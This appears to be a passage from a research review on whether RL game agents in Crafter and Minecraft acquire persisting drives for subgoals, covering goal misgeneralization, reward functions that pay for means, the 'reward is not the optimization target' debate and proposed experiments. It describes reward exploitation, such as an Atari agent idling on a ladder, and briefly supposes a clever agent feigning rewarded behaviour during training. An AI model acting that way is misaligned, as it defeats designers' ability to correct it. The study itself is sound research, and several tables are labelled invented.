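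The habit of collecting keys was harder to unlearn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the keys-and-chests game with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, which makes the returns easier to compare than in the original game. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of the two kinds collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. These agents did well on the substitute goal, so they weren't simply lost in an unfamiliar maze. In another of the team's games, where a mouse has to learn to seek a piece of cheese rather than the dish it usually lies on, 1% was enough.

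The difference may depend on how much reward each mistake loses. Going to an empty dish can lose the mouse its whole reward, whereas collecting a surplus key mostly delays the next chest, so each maze that distinguishes pursuing keys from pursuing chests teaches the agent less. Hunting on Peaceful is more like collecting a surplus key. If the comparison holds, a Minecraft agent might need many Peaceful episodes before it stopped hunting.

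Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried selecting the exceptions automatically during training, using *regret*, the gap between the best return an agent could get in a maze and the return it actually gets. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so a program that picks high-regret mazes will keep exposing the mistake. They proved that a policy which nearly minimises its worst-case regret can't show goal misgeneralization in any situation the program can choose. In their experiments, the strongest version of this method worked in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

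That version relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible return for each maze. Without it, the program had to use the best return the agent had ever achieved there. This worked badly in keys and chests because agents rarely did well by luck in mazes with few chests. The program therefore underestimated the best possible return and estimated little regret, and the method did worse than a fixed mixture of mazes. The program would face the same problem in Minecraft, where nobody can calculate the best possible return.

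### When the reward function pays for the means

In all these games, the reward function was correct, but the policy learned to treat a means as an end. This confusion can also start in the reward function, where even a slight degree of it can ruin an agent's behaviour, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

They use an example with three states, which are easiest to picture as waiting, standing at a door and collecting a prize. Waiting earns 0, standing at the door costs 1, and the prize pays a large amount $M$. At each step the agent can try to move on or stay where it is. From the waiting state, an attempt to move succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the door, moving leads straight to the prize, and after the prize the agent has to go back to waiting. An agent that always tries to move therefore earns, on average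 per step,

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a typical round has 100 steps of waiting, one step at the door and one step at the prize. The agent earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose that whoever wrote the reward function thought the door deserved some credit, since the agent has to pass through it, and gave it a reward of $b$ instead of −1. Staying at the door earns $b$ at every step. Moving on earns $\epsilon(M+b)/(1+2\epsilon)$ per step. Staying is better when

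$$b > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon} \approx 0.99$$

So a credit worth 1% of the prize is enough to keep the agent at the door forever. The agent then gets a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the lowest possible average in this world.

Marklund and colleagues model the flawed reward as $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$, a blend of the true reward and the value of each state, which is the future reward the agent can expect from there. With the numbers above, standing at the door has a value about 97 higher than waiting, because the prize is one step away, although its own reward is −1. Under the blended reward, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 2%. They prove more generally that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, a large enough prize and a long enough wait will trap the agent.

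They trace the damage to two features of the environment. The agent can reach the highly rewarded state only rarely, and it can stay in or keep returning to a promising state that earns less than average. Mining diamonds in Minecraft has the first feature, since a diamond takes many minutes to find. Whether it has the second depends on how the designers reward the steps on the way. DreamerV3 earned reward only for its first log in each episode, so collecting more logs earned it nothing further. Park and colleagues' gathering agent in Crafter earned reward for every item, which led it to make useless tools.

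Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from human judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function gave credit for getting close to the key, and finishing the level would have ended both the game and the reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

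Learned reward functions are prone to this error because people judge situations partly by what they lead to. Suppose someone compares two short Minecraft clips and prefers the one that ends with the player holding an iron pickaxe, because the player is then likely to get a diamond. The usual method treats the choice as reflecting only the reward within each clip, so it assigns reward to holding the pickaxe itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves in this way, with enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state world, an agent trained on this function would again stop at the door.

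The ladder agent scored well on its reward function, so the fault lay in the reward function and not the policy. The agents that hoarded keys scored badly on the reward they had trained on. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to separate a faulty reward function from goal misgeneralization. The same distinction applies to a Minecraft agent that keeps killing cows on Peaceful difficulty. If the agent is rewarded for every cow, it is doing what it was trained to do, and the designers should change the reward. If it is rewarded only for diamonds, it has a persisting drive to hunt and needs training in conditions where hunting doesn't help.

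### When paying for the means works better

Designers are sometimes right to reward an agent for a means. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function a designer should give an agent with a limited lifetime in which to learn. In their hungry-thirsty experiments, the agent lives in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The designer judges it only by how much of its life it spends free of hunger. But the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, so drinking is purely a means. The agents spent the most time free of hunger when their own reward also depended on thirst.

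An agent with unlimited experience wouldn't need the extra reward, because value would eventually spread back from eating to drinking, as it does from the diamond to the first tree. But a learner starts out not knowing that thirst prevents eating, and until it discovers this, it wastes attempts at the food. Reward for relieving thirst lets it learn to drink straight away.

A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treats evolution as the designer. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, but no animal could learn what to eat from that outcome, because it comes too late. An animal that finds food rewarding in itself can learn within a day. It then seeks food as an end, although food became rewarding because it was a means to leaving descendants.

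Park and colleagues' penalty for dying in Crafter had the same advantage, since it also led to more achievements. The case for rewarding an agent for eating is even stronger in Minecraft, because discounting leaves an agent rewarded only for diamonds with almost no reason to eat before it is in danger. A reward of 0.1 for each meal eaten when the hunger bar is low would give the agent an incentive it could learn from quickly. In a long episode, that agent might well find more diamonds than one rewarded for diamonds alone.

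An agent rewarded for eating might also learn to sprint in circles to make itself hungry again. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble under these conditions, where meals can be repeated and diamonds are hard to find. Potential-based shaping would remove this incentive by penalizing the agent for getting hungry as well as rewarding it for eating. Without such a safeguard, a built-in reward for food makes sense only if the agent can't collect it repeatedly by making itself hungry and will live where food is nearly always useful. The reward would help an agent survive on Hard difficulty but would waste its time on Peaceful.

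### Does training teach agents to want reward?

Training can leave an agent pursuing keys or shields, but *Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that it generally doesn't lead the agent to pursue reward itself. Turner, who had earlier led the work on optimal policies and power, defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. In his view, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever the network was doing when things went well. When a Minecraft agent kills a cow and later finds a diamond, training strengthens its responses to cows, hunger and ore, but not thoughts about a reward number, because the agent had none.

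Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show they will care about reward itself. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it produced people who care far more about food and friends than about spreading their genes. Selection for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it mines a diamond, selecting for reward is the same as selecting for diamonds. If diamonds are also the only blue blocks around, it is the same as selecting for blue blocks.

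The essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues the opposite. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose entire decision-making serves one fixed goal. The essay grants that a set of habits can be good enough in a narrow environment. But it argues that if training covers many different environments, including ones new to the agent, any substitute goal will diverge from the reward function in at least one of them, and the agent will lose reward there. Training will keep correcting the agent until its policy aims at what the reward function measures. Habits can't cover every situation in such a world, so training must also build something that produces new habits as needed, and it will shape that part to serve the reward function too.

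Comments under the essay dispute both steps. One objection is that the conclusion follows only if "enough variety" means enough to produce an agent that pursues the reward function, which makes the claim true by definition. Another is that each new environment may improve the agent's knowledge of what earns reward without changing what it wants. A clever agent that wanted something else could learn exactly which behavior training rewards and behave that way for as long as necessary, so training would never correct it. The essay's author accepts that training may leave the agent with a substitute goal, but still expects more variety to bring that goal closer to the reward function.

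The objection about clever agents matters little in Crafter or Minecraft, because a PPO agent trained from scratch does not represent the fact that it is in training. The question here is how much variety helps an agent. Neither essay discusses Minecraft, but their arguments imply the following for an agent trained to collect diamonds.

| Situation | If Turner is right | If selection favours pursuit of reward |
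|---|---|---|
| Hungry, with the diamond far away, as in training | Hunts | Hunts |
| Peaceful, which training never included | Keeps hunting if the sight of a cow is enough to trigger the habit | May keep hunting, because training never corrected it |
| A new situation in which food is useless, after very varied training | May still hunt if the scene resembles ones where hunting paid | Leaves the cows alone |
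| A choice between a diamond that earns nothing and reward without a diamond, if the agent understands both | Takes the diamond | Takes the reward |

The two accounts barely differ about the hungry agent or about what happens after narrow training, and the experiments with keys fit both. Turner would expect hoarding under narrow training. The selection argument predicts that hoarding disappears when the mazes are more varied, but Turner's account also allows for this, since hunting or hoarding that doesn't lead to reward stops being strengthened. The case in the third row would better distinguish the two accounts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to testing it, but they tested their agents on the same kind of exception they had mixed into training.

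The keys-and-chests results provide no evidence about the last row. Opening a chest and earning reward are the same event in that game, so an agent that has stopped hoarding might be pursuing either. Testing Turner's choice between the task and the reward requires a game in which one can happen without the other.

The answer may also depend on the training method. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the world. The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The case is easiest to make for an agent that plans each move by using a model to predict the reward from various courses of action and picking the one with the highest prediction. Such an agent is built to pursue predicted reward. On Peaceful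 it would ignore the cow, provided its model had learned that eating is pointless when the hunger bar is full. But if its reward predictor had learned to predict reward for getting beef, it would hunt for the same reason that the Atari agent stayed on its ladder.

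## How to test for a drive in a game agent

If an agent trained where food was scarce and hunts whenever it is hungry, hours of recorded play in the same world may not show whether it wants beef for the diamond's sake or for its own. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has the same difficulty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much such observation leaves open. They consider an agent that gets a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, so it takes each action $a$ in situation $s$ with some probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. The same behaviour is then optimal under every reward function of the form

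$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, $s'$ is the next situation, and $v$ can assign any number to each situation. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with $-v$ as the potential. So if an agent plays optimally for diamonds alone, an observer can describe it equally well as one that earns reward for every meal and loses that reward as it gets hungry again.

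An agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its reward function. With 10 situations and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, and further observation can't supply the other 10.

Observing an agent in a second environment can help identify its reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent acts optimally for the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two suitable discount factors, only one reward function fits its behavior in both cases, apart from an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether environments differ enough. Some environments are also more informative than others. *Multi-Modal,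 Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds that differ only in layout. Feedback in one is enough to recover a reward function that works in both, but feedback in the other isn't.

These proofs assume an agent that has learned to act optimally in each environment. If researchers freeze an agent trained to collect diamonds and move it to Peaceful difficulty, it has had no chance to learn there, so its behaviour will reflect old habits and mistakes as well as goals. Changing the environment can still rule out explanations for that behaviour, but it won't identify the agent's "true" reward function.

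### Making the food worthless

Animal psychologists have a standard test of whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or out of habit. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and others an aversion to the free food. In the test that followed, the lever delivered nothing, and the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the others.

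Both groups had acquired an aversion, so the aversion itself can't explain the difference between them. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that the lever delivered nothing during the test because a rat that got the food could learn from the test itself that pressing had bad results. Instead, the rats had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it passes this test and a habit if it continues regardless.

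The test doesn't show whether an agent wants something as a means or as an end. A rat that stops pressing the lever evidently wanted the food, but it may have wanted the taste or the nourishment. Likewise, if a Minecraft agent stopped hunting after beef made it ill, the beef could have been either a final goal or an instrumental subgoal. To find out which, researchers have to leave the beef as it is and remove only its usefulness for getting diamonds.

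Two later results matter for anyone who copies the method, because they show that the early steps of a chain can look like habits in an animal that is able to revise them. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half the rats were given an injection that made them ill straight after drinking the sugar water, and half got the injection six hours later. The next day, the rats that had been ill straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats did less of the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. A test on a Minecraft agent could mislead in the same way, since gathering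 wood is a very early step towards a diamond.

A goal-directed action can look like a habit if devaluation fails to make the reward unwanted. Researchers have often reported that long training turns goal-directed actions into habits, but many studies find no such change. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that some volunteers in earlier studies seemed habitual because they still wanted the food reward, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habits than one day, and most students adjusted their behaviour. Those who seemed habitual were more often people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly. A game agent could likewise seem habitual if killing cows is still worthwhile for a reason the researchers overlooked.

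### Devaluation for artificial agents

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to test learning algorithms. An agent learns to walk through a small grid to one of two exits, which give rewards of 4 and 2. The researchers then cut the better exit's reward to 1 and start the agent beyond a one-way passage, where it can discover the change but see only the area around that exit. Then they put it back in the middle of the grid. An agent that had learned a model of the grid and planned with it went to the other exit at once. Two learners without a model, Sarsa and Q-learning, needed more practice. Their lost performance was equivalent to about 15,000 steps of complete failure for Sarsa and 40,000 for Q-learning.

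*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports that modern agents with neural-network models also tend to adapt badly to local changes of this kind. One of them, MuZero, learns Atari games very efficiently but failed to adapt even on simple tasks.

These agents kept learning during the test. A frozen PPO agent can't learn, and its observations don't include reward, so if researchers stopped rewarding diamonds, it would keep mining them whatever its goals were. A useful test has to change something the agent can observe, such as its hunger bar or its inventory.

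### A test for each resource

Minecraft's own settings and commands cover some of the changes that a test would need:

| Change | What to count | Does Minecraft allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch hunger off | cows killed | Yes, on Peaceful, but that also removes most monsters and heals the player. A command can keep the bar full on other settings, though it speeds up healing |
| Give the best tool at the start | further pickaxes made | Yes, with a command |
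| Disable enchanting | detours to collect experience | Only partly: an add-on can remove the recipe for the enchanting table, but anvils still use experience |
| End the episode before hunger matters | cows killed | The training program sets the time limit, not the game |
| Make the resource cost some reward | detours taken at each price | Commands can place cows and diamond ore; the training program sets the reward |

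Minecraft doesn't normally let a player with a full hunger bar eat beef, so researchers testing for a food drive would have to count cows killed instead of meals eaten. Beef doesn't spoil, so an agent that kills cows when its hunger bar is full may be storing food for later.

A test for tools should start the agent with a diamond pickaxe. An agent with an iron pickaxe might sensibly make a spare in case it wears out, but it would have to break more than two blocks a second for ten minutes to wear out a diamond one. If the agent still stops to make a wooden pickaxe, it is following an old routine or values pickaxes for themselves. This conclusion holds only if the agent never earned milestone rewards for pickaxes.

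Experience points are the hardest to test. If the test disables enchanting, an agent can't tell until it tries to enchant, so an agent that is no longer training may keep collecting points because that is reasonable given what it learned. It would first need to train in the changed game, but that training could remove the drive. Craftax is no easier, because its experience points come from reaching new floors and can't be separated from progress through the game.

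Short episodes raise a similar problem. An agent without a clock in its observations cannot tell that the episode will end before it starves. Researchers would have to show it the time remaining, in both training and testing, and check whether it stops hunting near the end.

The last test measures how strong a drive is. Researchers could keep a useless cow in one place and vary the number of diamonds beyond it. A detour to the cow loses three times as much value with three diamonds as with one, so an agent that weighs beef against diamonds should stop for the cow less often when there are more diamonds. If the agent stops just as often, a reflex triggered by nearby cows is a more likely explanation. This test is better than moving the cow further away until the agent stops going to it. Distance also reduces the value of the detour, but it would weaken a reflex too.

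### Training and testing with hunger on and off

Crafter suits the main experiment better than Minecraft because its agents eat a cow on the spot and can do so with a full food bar. Such a meal adds nothing and can't be saved for later, so it can't be explained as preparation. Hoarding shields and keys could be, because more monsters or chests might appear.

Suppose researchers modify Craftax-Classic so that only diamonds earn reward, with no reward for eating a first cow or for health. They can add potential-based shaping to make the task learnable. They train one group of agents with hunger on and another with the food bar fixed at full. They then freeze every agent's weights, test it under both conditions, and count the cows it eats per 1,000 steps. The results below are invented, but the rate of 10 is realistic because the agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained in ForageWorld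 ate about 11 times per 1,000 steps.

| Training | Tested with hunger on | Tested with hunger off |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger on | 10 | 4 |
| Hunger off | 1 | 1 |

The persisting drive is the difference between the two groups when both play with hunger off, which is 4 − 1 = 3 cows. The figure of 4 alone would overstate it, because even agents that never needed food occasionally kill a cow, perhaps because it blocks their way. The drop from 10 to 4 in the top row is the eating that depends on hunger, and is evidence of instrumental behaviour.

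The bottom row also shows whether the manipulation worked. If agents trained with hunger off also ate 4 cows, the researchers would have overlooked some other benefit of killing cows, and the top row would not show a drive.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend a baseline of this kind for studies that describe machines as anxious, addicted or helpless. They point out that researchers can copy a machine exactly, unlike a patient, and compare it with a copy that lacks the experience in question. Here, each pair of agents should start from the same random weights and differ only in whether hunger was on during training. Testing every agent under both conditions also helps, because an agent that eats a lot in general will do so in both. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes the same precaution, with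 every mouse tested after filling up on the food it had earned and again after filling up on another flavour.

Agents that trained with hunger may spend more time on grassland, where the cows are, and so have more chances to eat, which would also confound the comparison. Starting all the agents in identical scenes, with a cow and a diamond at fixed distances, would remove this difference.

### One training run is one agent

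Running thousands of test episodes makes the figures for one agent very precise, but another agent trained in the same way may have turned out differently. Suppose the 4 in the table is an average over five agents, each trained from its own *seed* (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Here are two invented sets of results:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Average | Standard error |
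|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Set B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 4 | 3.3 |

If the comparison agents all eat 1 cow, the agents in both sets eat 3 more on average. Set A shows that this kind of training reliably produces a mild drive. In set B, four agents have no drive and one has a very strong drive to eat cows, so the average difference is smaller than its standard error.

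An experiment with five seeds can also miss a drive. If one in five training runs produced an agent like the last one in set B, there would be none in a set of five runs about a third of the time. With 20 runs, the risk falls to about 1%. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used five seeds, and Naderi and colleagues tested a single trained agent. Both samples are too small to show how often training produces a drive.

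### Do agents with different goals gather the same things?

All the agents in that experiment have the same goal, so it can't test instrumental convergence. To test that, researchers would have to train agents on unrelated goals and compare what they gather along the way. They should draw the goals at random from a long list.

Crafter's 22 achievements are a convenient list, but they are biased toward gathering wood. Thirteen of the 21 achievements other than collecting wood require it, because they involve a crafting table, a crafted tool, or materials that only a pickaxe can dig. Agents trained on these thirteen will all gather wood, which would show only that the game has a crafting tree. Food is a fairer test because no achievement apart from eating a cow strictly requires a cow, so an agent trained to collect iron or grow a plant has to learn for itself that eating helps.

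If the thesis is right, agents will eat more when their goal takes longer, and more than agents trained on the same goal with hunger turned off. An agent trained to pick up a sapling need not eat at all, because it will finish before it gets hungry. Researchers should count meals only until the agent reaches its goal, since after that it has no reason to do anything. They also have to leave out agents that never learned their task, because their failure to eat is weak evidence of what the goal requires.

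Ten goals may be too few to show that agents eat more than their comparison group on most goals. If they ate more on 8 of 10 goals drawn from a large set, the true share across the whole set could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### Scoring how goal-directed an agent is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common scale for comparing an agent's drive for food with its drive for diamonds, which counting cows can't provide. The measure, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

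To compute the score, researchers first pick a possible goal, such as eating cows. They then construct a series of imaginary agents that pursue it with different degrees of skill, from none to perfect, and whose actions are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the real one than blind guessing does:

$$\text{MEG} = \text{average total over all decisions of}\ \log\frac{\text{probability the best-fitting agent gives to the action taken}}{\text{probability from blind guessing}}$$

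MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so researchers still have to check the direction.)

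The score accounts for how easy a goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world with a cliff, even a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. By the same logic, an agent that often eats in a field crowded with cows would score lower than one that crosses a desert to find a cow.

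In ordinary play, however, MEG can't distinguish some means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect the final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. In a simplified game where the agent's choices affect whether it gets a diamond only through whether it has an iron pickaxe, an agent that wants only diamonds would score at least as high for pickaxes as for diamonds. Food is different, because an agent that wants it only when hungry may not appear to pursue food in general.

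MEG could therefore be most useful in the hunger experiment. Researchers would score each agent for eating with hunger turned off. If the drive persisted, agents trained with hunger would score higher than those trained without it. The score would be difficult to calculate for Crafter because it requires running many imaginary agents in the game, and MacDermott and colleagues have tried MEG only on a grid of 40 squares.

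*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internal activity, and finds conceptual and technical problems in MEG's definition. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses to look at. This is a serious problem for measuring how goal-directed an agent is overall, but it matters less for the hunger experiment, which only compares two groups of agents on the same outcome in the same scenes.

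### Which test detects what

| Test | Sense of subgoal it can detect | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Watching ordinary play | Instrumental behaviour | Many goals and habits produce the same play |
| Counterfactual edits to the critic's input | Learned value | The critic doesn't choose the actions |
| Probes combined with steering | Represented subgoal | The network may store the subgoal in a form nobody has looked for |
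| Hunger on or off, in training and in the test | Instrumental behaviour and persisting drive | Cows may be worth killing for another reason |
| Best tool given at the start | Persisting drive | Milestone rewards, or a sensible wish for spares |
| Enchanting disabled | Persisting drive | The agent can't see that experience has become useless |
| Episode too short for hunger to matter | Persisting drive | The agent doesn't know when the episode will end |
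| A price in forgone reward | Strength of a persisting drive | A reflex that fades with distance looks like a response to the price |
| Training on unrelated achievements | Instrumental behaviour shared across goals | The game's crafting tree forces some of the overlap |
| MEG | Instrumental behaviour, or a persisting drive once the resource is useless | A necessary means can score as high as the end |
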